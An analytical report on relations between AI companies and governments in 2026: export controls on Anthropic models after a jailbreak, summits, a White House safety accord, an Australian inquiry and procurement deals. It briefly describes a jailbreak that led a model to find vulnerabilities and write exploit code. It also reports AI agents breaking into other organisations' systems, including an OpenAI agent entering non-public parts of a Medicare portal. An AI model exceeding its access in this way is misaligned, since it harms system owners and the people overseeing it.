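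At 1 pm on 12 June, the government telephoned Anthropic and told it to withdraw both models because of a national security threat, an Anthropic source told Axios (2026). The caller gave no details. Anthropic tried to find out what the threat was, but the government held to its demand and the 90-minute deadline passed. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, acting on Trump's instructions, also called Amodei to say that a letter was coming. It arrived at 5:21 pm. Amodei realised that the models would have to go offline and called back. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). By about 10 pm nobody could use either model.

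The shutdown also affected foreign governments. Chatham House notes that the European Union negotiated with Anthropic for weeks over access to Mythos, received an offer in early June and lost it within days. Washington can thus withdraw access that an AI company has offered to a foreign government.

### The stated reason for the controls

The government gave different reasons in writing and in conversation. Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters report in Dawn. The letter relied on a power to control emerging technologies under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which an export-control expert told Reuters the Commerce Department had never used before. In conversation, officials talked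 about the jailbreak. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that night, that the letter gave no specifics and that it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak.

The two reasons are compatible, since a foreign intelligence service could use a jailbreak to exploit the model's hacking abilities. But a ban on foreign users is an odd remedy for a flaw that American users could also use. The government later lifted the ban because Anthropic had improved its safeguards, although the company still had no reliable way to check users' nationality. This suggests that the jailbreak was the real concern and that the risk of diversion abroad gave Commerce a legal basis to act. That basis was doubtful, because customers use these models remotely, and experts told Reuters that the export regulations do not control remote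 access.

The jailbreak itself seems to have been minor. Anthropic says that Amazon's prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, and its first statement had not mentioned the exploit code. But *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government* (Kahn, 2026) reports that more than 100 independent security experts signed an open letter making a similar argument.

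The two sides also disagree about how they treated each other, and nearly all the evidence on this comes from unnamed people. The table draws on Kahn, Dawn and Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

| Question | Administration officials and people familiar with their thinking | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| Who was responsible for releasing a model with this weakness? | Anthropic knew a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway | The government helped test Fable 5 and explicitly approved its release |
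| Did officials have to threaten controls over the telecoms company? | They did threaten controls after learning of its access | Anthropic revoked access without any such threat |
| How did Anthropic first react to Amazon's report? | It said the issue was not real and refused to act | It did not refuse to resolve the issue |
| Was Amodei available when the White House called? | No, he was aloof | He was on the phone within 75 minutes |

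The accounts of the release could both be true. Anthropic had said at launch that it was probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so officials could have known this when they approved Fable 5. The accounts of Anthropic's first reaction may also conflict less than they seem to. Kahn, citing Politico, writes that Amodei declined a request to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily and that Bessent told him this was "a bad decision". Officials could have taken Amodei's answer as a refusal to deal with the problem, even if Anthropic was willing to fix the model while it stayed online.

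### How Anthropic got the controls lifted

On Saturday 13 June, Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, held calls with Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder who runs its computing, and Sarah Heck, its head of policy (Quartz 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal). Amodei also called officials that weekend. Three senior technical staff flew to Washington and met officials at the Commerce Department on Monday. By Tuesday the two sides had reached an impasse, according to Herrera and Nolan.

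The work then became more technical. A US official told Axios that Anthropic wanted to show it had already solved the problem, but CAISI and the NSA said its changes were not good enough. Anthropic then made more changes. Another source said that Brown could go through the models' behaviour under stress line by line with government specialists.

On 26 June, Lutnick sent a letter allowing a group of trusted American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He addressed it to Brown, though his 12 June letter had gone to Amodei, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. On 30 June, he withdrew the controls on both models.

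The controls were much easier to impose than to remove. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the controls had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one, S&P Global (2026) reports. But Anthropic had to satisfy several agencies to get them lifted. That is difficult for a company that is close to only one department, especially when officials disagree about who is in charge. Anthropic needed both Cairncross and Bessent, but Cairncross thought the Treasury had become too involved in AI policy, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026).

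### What Anthropic conceded

According to the law firm Spencer Fane, Lutnick's letter of 30 June lists three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on protocols and standards for current and future releases, and to tell the government about malicious activity.

Anthropic published a more detailed list:

- Designated agencies get expanded early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, and can test the safeguards before a broad release.
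- Anthropic tells the government quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and shares its threat reports before publishing them.
- It sets up teams to work on government priorities and provides a "significant compute allocation" for government testing and research.
- It works with the government and other developers on a voluntary security standard.

The company had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. It also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before.

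It is hard to say how much of this was a real concession. Anthropic describes the list as a mix of existing work and new proposals, and it had been working with government testers for nearly two years. It already wanted a common industry standard. The clearest concessions were the stricter classifier and the staff and computing power, though Anthropic did not say how much computing power it would provide. Neither list gives the government a veto over future releases. Anthropic also continued to argue that the government should intervene only through a clear legal process.

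Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought that of the old safeguards, it is less obvious why Anthropic had to strengthen them. Officials may have wanted this particular jailbreak blocked, however strong the rest of the system was, because Jassy had reported it to a cabinet secretary.

### The messenger or the concessions

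Several accounts credit Brown with the repair. Curi (2026) calls him "instrumental" in *Lutnick*, an Axios report from September, and Kahn describes the choice of Brown and Heck as an attempt to make the dispute less personal. People around the administration had talked about it in personal terms. One source told Axios in June that a solution might simply require an "attitude fix". But another source said Amodei never stepped aside for someone else to replace him.

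The timing suggests that Anthropic's concessions ended the controls. Brown was talking to Lutnick and Cairncross the day after the shutdown, but three days later the controls were still in place and the talks had stalled. The controls ended only after CAISI and the NSA had rejected some fixes and Anthropic had made others. Lutnick gave a similar explanation in September when asked whether he trusted Amodei, telling Axios, "We trust Anthropic" and "They've done what we asked."

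But Brown's role and the concessions are hard to separate. He could discuss technical changes with specialists and have the company make them, and as head of computing he was well placed to promise computing power. A better-connected lobbyist could have done neither. Outside pressure was also growing. Allies raised the issue at the G7 summit in mid-June, and a congressional letter to Lutnick on 18 June, published by Rep. Liccardo's office as *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), said his action raised important questions for the wider AI industry.

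The government probably would not have lifted the controls without the technical changes, and Brown probably made it easier to agree on them. His personal influence may have been greater after June, when he became a regular partner for Lutnick and appeared on stage with him. His influence did not extend to the Pentagon, which still treated Anthropic as a supply-chain risk.

### OpenAI and other companies

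OpenAI was on much better terms with the administration that month than Anthropic was. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, sat beside Trump at a G7 discussion on 17 June, while Amodei sat across the room. Nine days later OpenAI began a preview of its new GPT-5.6 models. At the government's request, only a few trusted partners could use them at first, and OpenAI told the government who they were, according to Mayer Brown (2026). OpenAI called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for later releases. A source told Axios in early July that the company was having daily technical discussions with officials and could not see what Anthropic was negotiating.

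Good relations did not spare OpenAI from restrictions, although they may have made the restrictions gentler. OpenAI received a request before its general release, while Anthropic received a legal order three days after its own. But if Politico's account is right, officials had also asked Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily, and Amodei declined. OpenAI may therefore have been treated more gently more because it agreed than because it was in favour. Agreeing was also easier for OpenAI, since it did not have to withdraw a product that customers were already using.

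OpenAI did not like the arrangement either. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on the expected return of Fable 5 quotes an OpenAI blog post saying that "this kind of government access process" should not become the long-term default. Both companies were asking the administration to set out a formal procedure.

Meta's case also suggests that personal relations can achieve only so much. Kahn describes how Mark Zuckerberg courted Trump and Meta hired Dina Powell McCormick, a deputy national security adviser in Trump's first term. The company still failed to get Trump to drop the government's antitrust case against it.

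After the June dispute, Google, Microsoft and Amazon joined Anthropic in drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. Jailbreaks would be rated on how much they add to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack they allow, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack, and how easy they are to find. By Anthropic's account of the evidence, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first measure. The government was also discussing voluntary standards with the leading developers, according to Fortune (2026), which cites the Financial Times. If officials adopt a scale like this, their decisions should depend less on which chief executive they are talking to.

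### Duty, sales pitch or leverage

When a company tells officials that its new model is dangerous, as in the Mythos briefings, it may be doing its duty, advertising the model or strengthening its bargaining position.

Anthropic presents such disclosures as a responsibility. Officials who protect banks and power grids need to know about a new hacking tool before criminals have something similar, and only the developer can tell them early. Anthropic's conduct in April supports this view. It kept Mythos Preview off the open market, which must have cost it sales, and let security agencies advise on who should have the model.

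Officials hostile to Anthropic saw the briefings as a sales campaign. One agreed that the government had to evaluate every leading model but accused Anthropic of "fear tactics", and told Axios that the company was succeeding in using Mythos "to find friendly ears in the government". David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, had accused Anthropic the previous October of using fear to capture its regulators. The briefings did have the effect the official described, since agencies that heard about the danger wanted the product. But they would have wanted it whatever Anthropic's motives were, because a model that can find flaws is useful to defenders as well as attackers.

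No report shows Anthropic using leverage in the strict sense, which would mean making access to Mythos conditional on something else, such as a settlement with the Pentagon. Intelligence agencies were testing the model while the lawsuits continued. Anthropic hardly needed to make a threat, though, because the blacklisting did more harm to the government once agencies wanted the model. A source close to the negotiations told Axios before the April meeting that it would be "grossly irresponsible" for the government to go without it.

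The warnings also gave officials an argument against the company. In June, an administration official told Politico that a company could not say its product might destroy the world and then expect the government to stay out of it. Anthropic answered that its warnings concerned Mythos without strong safeguards and that Amazon's jailbreak had not unlocked the abilities it had warned about. The distinction is technically sound, but Anthropic was asking officials to take its word that the danger was small, two months after they had learned to take its word that the model was dangerous.

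Jassy's call shows that a company's interests are not always a good guide to its motives. Amazon had invested billions of dollars in Anthropic, so the warning is hard to see as a sales pitch. Amazon told Axios only that governments often ask for its advice on security risks. The warning seems to have led to a much stronger response than the technical evidence justified. Officials need their own people to test such claims, preferably before they send the letter, instead of guessing why an executive has called. CAISI and the NSA did this kind of testing with Anthropic's fixes.

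## Public appearances: summits, signings, hearings and company events

In September 2026, Brown appeared on stage with Lutnick at Lutnick's event. Whoever runs a public event chooses the speakers and usually the questions, so it helps to sort appearances by host. The host may be a government, the company itself or, at an international meeting, a third party that invites both executives and officials. When a parliamentary committee calls a company to a hearing, the company controls little except whom it sends.

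### Government events

The Commerce Department and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy hosted the G20 Innovation Ministerial in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, on 1 and 2 September 2026. Ministers from the G20, a group of large economies, watched officials interview technology executives. According to Dünya's *G20 üyelerinden inovasyon için ortak bildiri*, Lutnick interviewed Brown, Altman, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Alex Karp of the data company Palantir. Michael Kratsios, who directs the science office, interviewed Elon Musk, Zuckerberg and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

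Lutnick introduced Brown on the second day and invited him to tell his story, because the ministers did not "know you so well". Curi reports that Brown said he loved a post from that week in which Trump called data centres a source of prosperity. Brown added that data centres create jobs, pay taxes and, as companies now design them, bring more power to the grid. He also mentioned Anthropic's support for the administration's ratepayer pledge, which is meant to protect electricity customers from the cost of data centres.

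Brown's praise was useful to the administration because local opposition to data centres had grown in both parties and Anthropic had spent much of the year fighting the government. In return, a cabinet secretary introduced Anthropic to ministers from many countries. Some of their governments had lost access to Anthropic's models in June, so the introduction may have helped the company with customers as well as with the administration.

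Lutnick also sought the ministers' support for the Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies. All G20 members endorsed the principles, which call on countries to invest in research and help bring it to market, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *G20 Innovation Ministerial Concludes with Consensus Statement* (2026). Business Standard's *US secures G20 support for light-touch rules on AI, emerging tech* adds that the principles are non-binding. They advise governments to write rules sector by sector, avoid creating new AI regulators and consider the downsides of delaying a useful product. The G20's leaders will vote on them in December.

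The executives supported this position as people who build the technology. Huang told reporters that governments should regulate "practical and actual harm" and leave hypothetical harm alone. Business Standard reports that Altman backed the administration's hands-off approach, while InfoCom's *Συναίνεση του G20 σε αμερικανικό πλαίσιο για πιο ευέλικτους κανόνες ΤΝ* (2026) reports that he and Hassabis raised the need for international standards and oversight. He may have done both, since a company can want light domestic rules and common international safety tests.

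Trump had used a similar format on 21 January 2025, the day after his inauguration, to announce Stargate, a venture to build AI data centres in the United States. Altman, Oracle's Larry Ellison and SoftBank's Masayoshi Son joined him at the White House. They planned to invest $500 billion of private money over four years, starting with $100 billion immediately. Altman told Trump they could not have done it without him, although Ellison said construction in Texas was already under way. Trump got to announce a large investment, and OpenAI got his public backing and a promise of help with electricity. Musk, who was then advising Trump and suing OpenAI, wrote that the backers did not have the money.

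At the White House dinner on 4 September 2025, the executives took turns thanking Trump and telling him how much they would invest. Guests included Altman, Zuckerberg, Apple's Tim Cook, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Google's Sundar Pichai. Musk said he was invited but could not attend. Huang was also absent, and nobody from Anthropic was on the guest list. Zuckerberg said Meta would spend at least $600 billion by 2028, and a microphone then picked up him telling Trump that he hadn't been sure which number the president wanted. Meta repeated the figure in a formal announcement two months later, so it was more than a remark to please Trump, but the exchange shows the pressure on executives to name a large sum.

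### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Amodei, Pichai, Zuckerberg, Musk and Huang signed for their companies, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed for his. The commitments take up one page. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company should have:

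- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment (whether it acts as its developers intend) during training and use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should stop models from hacking into other systems unintentionally.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
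- An independent committee of the company's board oversees the work and receives the auditors' reports.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards. The text allows for turning the four steps into law "over time", but it creates no legal duty now. Trump called the accord "morally binding", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*.

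According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the accord neither creates a common, government-appointed auditor nor specifies a testing method, so each company can presumably choose its own. The Biden administration's agreement with seven companies had the same gap. Associated Press' *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023) noted that some of that agreement's commitments called for third-party oversight but didn't say who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The new accord is at least more specific about who inside each company should receive the findings.

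Amazon and Microsoft had joined the 2023 agreement. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and Nadella attended the 2026 meeting without signing, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, and two Palantir executives also attended but did not sign. Huang did sign, and Nvidia is best known for its chips, so the accord was not only for model developers.

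The pact let Trump respond to a run of incidents in which AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems without proposing any rules, and it gave the companies his approval to police themselves. The two sides disagreed about what should follow. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei told reporters the pact was only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

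Trump also told reporters that the executives had agreed to win over opponents of data centres by giving more money to local schools or taking steps to reduce energy costs, according to an earlier version of the Associated Press story. The accord's four layers include no such commitment, and the only evidence that the executives made one is Trump's account.

### Company events for officials

In September 2025, Anthropic held its own event in Washington, the Futures Forum, which combined a sales pitch with a policy argument. Kate Jensen, its head of sales and partnerships, warned that China was adopting AI faster than the United States and said hundreds of thousands of government workers already used Claude. She also promoted Anthropic's offer to provide Claude to federal agencies for $1, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic makes its pitch to DC*.

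Amodei then asked for rules, including export controls on China and a "basic transparency requirement" that would make developers disclose how they test their models. FedScoop notes that some competitors were pushing for lighter regulation. His interviewer was Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, so nobody on stage was likely to ask whether a company selling to the government should also advise it on regulation.

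Officials at such an event can learn about a product and a company's views without committing to anything. The company can choose its message, but a friendly interview doesn't test it, and the important conversations may come later. Clark and Amodei went on to meet policymakers on Capitol Hill that week.

### The UN Security Council

France convened a Security Council meeting on AI on 23 September 2026, during the UN General Assembly. Altman spoke in person and Amodei by video. The meeting gave both companies a chance to disagree publicly with the White House. The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*.

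Amodei said that badly managed AI could be a risk to all humanity. According to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026), he asked for a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, common standards for testing models, and evaluation methods that keep up with the technology. Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026) adds that he also called for international reporting of serious safety incidents. Altman wanted international standards, fast and accurate incident reports, and secure channels for sharing them.

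Both men also promised restraint. Amodei said Anthropic would slow down "as much as necessary" to make each release safe, and Altman said OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again. But both companies had released new models within the previous week, according to ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026). This does not prove that either promise was false, because each company could have judged its new model safe, and the promises left that judgement entirely to the companies.

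Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told the council not to accept the companies' claim that they are "trapped in a race", according to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*. He said the race comes from the companies' own choices. His objection is strongest against a company that cites its competitors as the reason for going faster. Altman had partly conceded the point by denying that OpenAI was locked into a race. Amodei would presumably reply that one company's restraint does not slow the others.

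France used the session to argue for an international framework. RMF24's *Bez porozumienia ws. AI na szczycie ONZ* reports that Kratsios opposed global regulation on behalf of the United States and that the meeting ended without an international agreement. The two companies kept their access to the White House despite the public disagreement. Altman attended a dinner there with Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, the next day, and Amodei signed the accord six days after the UN meeting.

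### The Australian inquiry

An OpenAI agent got into non-public parts of a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, on 18 June 2026. OpenAI learnt of the breach in August but told the government only on 10 September, by emailing a publicly available address, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. The prime minister disclosed it publicly later that month.

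Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* reports that a parliamentary committee investigating AI then called OpenAI to give evidence. Altman declined to appear, so Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, flew to Sydney for the hearing on 6 October. The Straits Times took Kwon's seniority as a sign that OpenAI was serious about repairing the relationship, but thought Altman could have done more to persuade the public. Sending Kwon also kept Altman, the company's best-known figure, away from an apology.

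Kwon apologised and said OpenAI should have told those affected much sooner. He accepted that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. He said OpenAI would welcome a mandatory reporting regime for AI-related cyber incidents, which the government was considering. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that the committee's chair, Jo Briskey, called the Medicare incident "utterly unacceptable". Anthropic's head of safeguards, Dave Orr, also testified that his company knew of no similar incidents involving Australian government websites.

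At a hearing, legislators get answers that a company would probably not volunteer at its own event. OpenAI got a chance to explain the delay and show that it was cooperating while the government considered whether the breach had violated Australian law. The executives' hosts at the White House and in Chapel Hill, by contrast, wanted the events to go well.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if it costs nothing to make, does not bind the speaker and cannot be verified. A costly signal is an action that would be too expensive for a company unless its claims were true.

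Suppose officials treat a company better if they believe it is careful, and this treatment is worth *b* to the company. A signal costs a careful company *c* and a careless one *C*. Officials can use it to tell the companies apart if *c* < *b* < *C*, because then only the careful company gains by sending it. A speech about safety fails this test because it costs both companies almost nothing. An external audit could pass because a careless company risks exposure. The accord reduces that risk by letting companies choose their auditors and by having the reports go to the company's own board, with no stated duty to publish them.

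Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel showed in 1982 that a listener can still learn from cheap talk when the speaker's interests are close enough to the listener's. Lutnick could reasonably believe Brown's praise for data centres, because Anthropic needs them to train and run its models. He could learn much less from it about whether Anthropic would accept the administration's wishes on military AI, where the company's interests and the administration's differed.

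According to the political scientist James Fearon, a speaker can make a promise credible by spending money in advance or by making the promise painful to break later. The table uses the second as a test of the main promises from these events.

| Event | What companies promised | How outsiders could check | What breaking the promise would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate announcement | $500 billion of investment over four years | Construction and company accounts, in part | Embarrassment |
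| White House dinner | Large investments in the United States | Company accounts, though firms decide what to include | Embarrassment and perhaps Trump's favour |
| G20 ministerial | Support for the ratepayer pledge | Power contracts and electricity bills, in part | Local opposition and perhaps Trump's favour |
| UN Security Council | To slow down as much as safety requires | No agreed measure | Little, because a breach is hard to show |
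| White House Accord | Four layers of control | Audit reports, if companies publish them | Embarrassment, and possibly a deception case |
| Australian inquiry | Immediate notice of breaches; a review of tests since November 2025 | Affected organisations can compare dates | Lost trust and a stronger case for regulation |

None of these appearances created a promise to the host that a court could enforce. The accord may come closest, though indirectly. The Federal Trade Commission has long sued companies for deceiving consumers when they break their own privacy policies. A company that advertised external audits it had never arranged might be sued for the same reason, although no one has tested this idea on the accord.

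OpenAI's promises in Sydney were the most specific, and it was already spending money on them. It had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents. Information Age reports that it was spending over $500,000 a day on computing to search about 50 petabytes of data for other incidents. This is a weak costly signal in Fearon's first sense, because OpenAI had a strong interest in finding further breaches before anyone else did. Kwon's support for mandatory reporting cost nothing that day, but it would make later lobbying against such a law look bad.

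On 28 September, the day before the accord, OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Delaying a product gives up revenue, so this was much better evidence of restraint than Altman's speech at the UN. Nothing suggests that the speech caused the delay.

### Did any appearance change a decision?

The best evidence of influence would be an official's stated plan from before an event, a different decision afterwards, and a document or testimony linking the change to what an executive said. Drafts of a rule or statement could also show influence if a company's wording entered the text after the event. Comparing companies that attended with similar ones that did not would also help.

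The known dates make it less likely that company appearances at the G20 meeting influenced US policy. The day before Brown spoke, Stan (2026) reported in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* that, according to a White House official, Washington would press other countries not to create new AI oversight bodies. Lutnick said in an interview that same day that he trusted Anthropic. He had already lifted the export controls in June, after private talks and technical changes. Brown's appearance therefore looks like a result of the repaired relationship, although it may also have strengthened that relationship. The executives might have helped persuade other countries to accept the Carolina Principles, but no minister has credited them in a published account.

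The Stargate announcement has a similar problem. Trump had declared a national energy emergency on 20 January, a day before he promised to help the project with electricity. The American position at the UN was the same before and after Altman and Amodei spoke. On the morning of the accord, Trump promised never to "stifle" AI, and the agreement he had by that afternoon did not require him to impose anything. The accord may make legislation less likely by giving Congress a reason to wait, but it is too recent to tell.

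Attendance is also a poor guide to which companies later do well. Huang missed the September 2025 dinner, and the administration still allowed Nvidia to resume selling advanced chips to China. Meta attended and had a large investment to announce, but its efforts to court Trump did not end the government's antitrust case, as Kahn described. These are only two cases, and both companies had other ways of reaching officials.

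Australia may provide a better test of influence. The government was considering mandatory incident reporting before Kwon testified, so adopting it would not by itself show that he influenced the decision. The case would be much stronger if the final rules used deadlines or definitions that OpenAI proposed to the committee and that did not appear in earlier drafts.

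## Agencies as customers and as testers of models

AI companies sell government agencies access to their models. Under testing agreements, they also give government researchers models, often before release, so the researchers can find out what the models can do. Neither arrangement is lobbying, but both can affect it. They bring company staff into regular contact with officials, and an agency that buys access may come to want the company to do well.

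### How an agency buys a model

Many civilian agencies buy AI through the General Services Administration (GSA). GSA negotiates prices and terms with a supplier and lists the product on its Multiple Award Schedule, a set of long-term contracts open to the whole government. A listing doesn't commit any agency to buy. An agency that wants the product places an order, often with a reseller such as Carahsoft, and checks that the product is secure enough for the data it will handle.

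Resellers make these sales hard to trace. On the government's spending website, Harris and Cho found only one contract with Anthropic, an $18,960 State Department award from 2026. The Federal Communications Commission ordered Claude twice that year through the reseller Carahsoft, so a search for Anthropic contracts would probably miss those orders.

In July 2025, the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office used its own purchasing authority to make awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI (CDAO, 2025). The Pentagon could spend up to $200 million under each award but did not commit to spending close to that much. In June, OpenAI had announced a one-year contract worth up to $200 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026). The Pentagon committed only about $2 million of that at signing, according to its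 contract notice.

Anthropic's award was an "other transaction agreement", a flexible contract that is exempt from most procurement rules and that the Pentagon often uses for prototypes. FedScoop quotes Kate Jensen, Anthropic's head of sales, saying in September 2025, two months after the award, that the company was using the agreement "to scope pilots", meaning that it was still working out what to build.

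A contract also sets conditions of use. AI suppliers commonly have a usage policy, and Anthropic's had an addendum for military and intelligence customers that prohibited mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to Mondaq's *ICYMI*. Contract negotiators can therefore decide a public policy question, such as whether a model may direct a weapon, without a hearing or a published rule.

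### OpenAI's agreement and the classified networks

On 27 February 2026, Trump told agencies to drop Anthropic after its talks with the Pentagon failed. The same day, OpenAI agreed to deploy its models on classified Pentagon systems. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces parts of the contract. The Pentagon may use the system for "all lawful purposes", but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

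OpenAI has other safeguards besides this wording. It runs the models only in the cloud, arguing that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device itself. It also controls the safety software, keeps engineers with security clearances involved, and can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. OpenAI believes this combination gives better protection than any earlier agreement for classified work, including Anthropic's.

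Critics said the agreement still allowed domestic surveillance, and Altman went back to the Pentagon to change it. On 2 March, OpenAI published additional terms that prohibit intentional surveillance of Americans, including through the use of personal data bought from commercial suppliers. The Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. Axios reported the next day that the two sides had agreed on the language but had not formally signed it. Altman admitted that "we shouldn't have rushed to get this out on Friday", according to MLex's *OpenAI amends US defense contract that CEO deems 'rushed' in retrospect* (2026). The Intercept (2026) argued that OpenAI's muddled messages that week had only raised more questions about what it was willing to do for the government.

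The new terms deal with bought data, which was probably the largest gap. But they prohibit only "intentional" or "deliberate" surveillance, so they may not cover information about Americans that the Pentagon collects while looking for something else. No law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons, as Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) points out in a letter to the defence secretary, so the limit on weapons depends largely on the Pentagon's own policy, which it can change.

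OpenAI responds that the contract refers to laws and policies as they exist today, so later changes would not loosen it. The published excerpts only partly support this. They give a date for the Pentagon's directive on testing autonomous weapons, but not for the "Department policy" mentioned in the sentence about human control. OpenAI's technical controls may be the stronger protection, because they do not depend on how a court reads that sentence.

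The Pentagon broadened its group of AI suppliers on 1 May. The War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announces deals with SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. All eight may deploy their technology on classified networks for "lawful operational use". The announcement gives no prices and no other limits on use. Warren asked for the full contracts. She also asked whether all eight companies had the same terms and why the Pentagon had chosen Reflection, which had not yet released a model to the public.

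The Pentagon says that having many suppliers prevents "vendor lock", or dependence on one of them. It also gives the Pentagon more leverage in negotiations. Warren cites a New York Times report that officials hoped the May deals would push Anthropic to accept the "any lawful use" standard.

These contracts can also give a company a say in policy. OpenAI says it would take part in a working group the Pentagon planned, where AI developers, cloud providers, and the Pentagon's policy and operational staff would discuss privacy and national security. OpenAI also advocated on a competitor's behalf while negotiating its own contract. It asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company and to try to settle with Anthropic, and it told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk.

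### What a one-dollar price buys

In August 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each offered their products to federal agencies for $1 through OneGov, a GSA programme that negotiates a single deal for the whole government. Google and xAI charged less. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* reports that by May 2026, agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, making them available to about 3.4 million people. The table compares the early prices with the terms listed in GSA's *Buy SI* on 25 November 2026. AI companies measure use in tokens, which are small units of text.

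| Company | Early price | Terms in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $1 per agency | 50% off tokens until December 2028 |
| Anthropic | $1 | 40% off tokens until January 2029 |
| Google | $0.47 per agency | $0.47 per agency until February 2027 |
| xAI | $0.42 per agency | $0.42 per agency until March 2027 |

Accounts differ on whether Anthropic charged $1 per agency or per user. FedScoop's *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month* describes the price as per user. But the FCC's July order totaled $1, which fits a per-agency price better unless the pilot had only one user.

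GSA treats these offers as discounts. In September 2026, it credited its AI agreements with about $1.4 billion in savings, without explaining the calculation. If the figure compares the promotional prices with list prices, it is probably too high, because agencies will order far more of a product at a dollar than they would have at full price.

The offers do not look much like gifts intended to win favour. They went to agencies, not individual officials, and because competitors made similar offers, no company stood out as generous. Any goodwill Anthropic's offer earned did not prevent Trump from ordering every agency, six months later, to stop using the company's products.

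The third possibility is that the companies wanted agencies to become dependent on their tools. Jessica Tillipman, who studies government procurement at George Washington University, argues that agencies become attached to a tool through habit, even when switching is technically possible. Staff save projects in it and build their routines around it. When the promotional price ends, the supplier can charge more than its competitors, as long as the difference is smaller than the cost of moving that work elsewhere. Tillipman notes that federal purchasing rules already warn against introductory prices below cost.

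The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) provides the best evidence for Tillipman's argument. It gave Claude to its workforce in December 2025. In October 2026, with the $1 offer about to expire, HHS said it would award Anthropic a contract without a competition because only Claude could continue the existing service. FedScoop's *HHS to make sole-source award to Anthropic ahead of broader AI competition* quotes Tillipman's objection that the notice describes fairly general chatbot functions. She took the notice as an admission that the department depended on Claude. HHS replied that the contract was a six-month bridge to a longer-term arrangement.

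But HHS had stopped using Claude during Trump's ban that spring. David Timm, a government-contracts lawyer, told FedScoop that the department had been "able to muddle through", presumably with other models (*HHS sole-source award to Anthropic continues to raise questions*). It seems that officials could switch models but relied on Claude enough to want to avoid doing so.

The renewal terms also suggest that the companies have limited power over their customers. OpenAI and Anthropic moved to prices well below their standard rates, with no minimum purchase, and Google's offer remains nearly free, so agencies have an alternative. Agencies' bills could still rise sharply. If an agency's staff use tokens worth $1 million at standard prices in a year, OpenAI's 50 per cent discount leaves it paying $500,000 for something that used to cost a dollar. An analyst quoted in FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov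 agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* warns that the total is also hard to predict, because a few heavy users can account for much of the cost.

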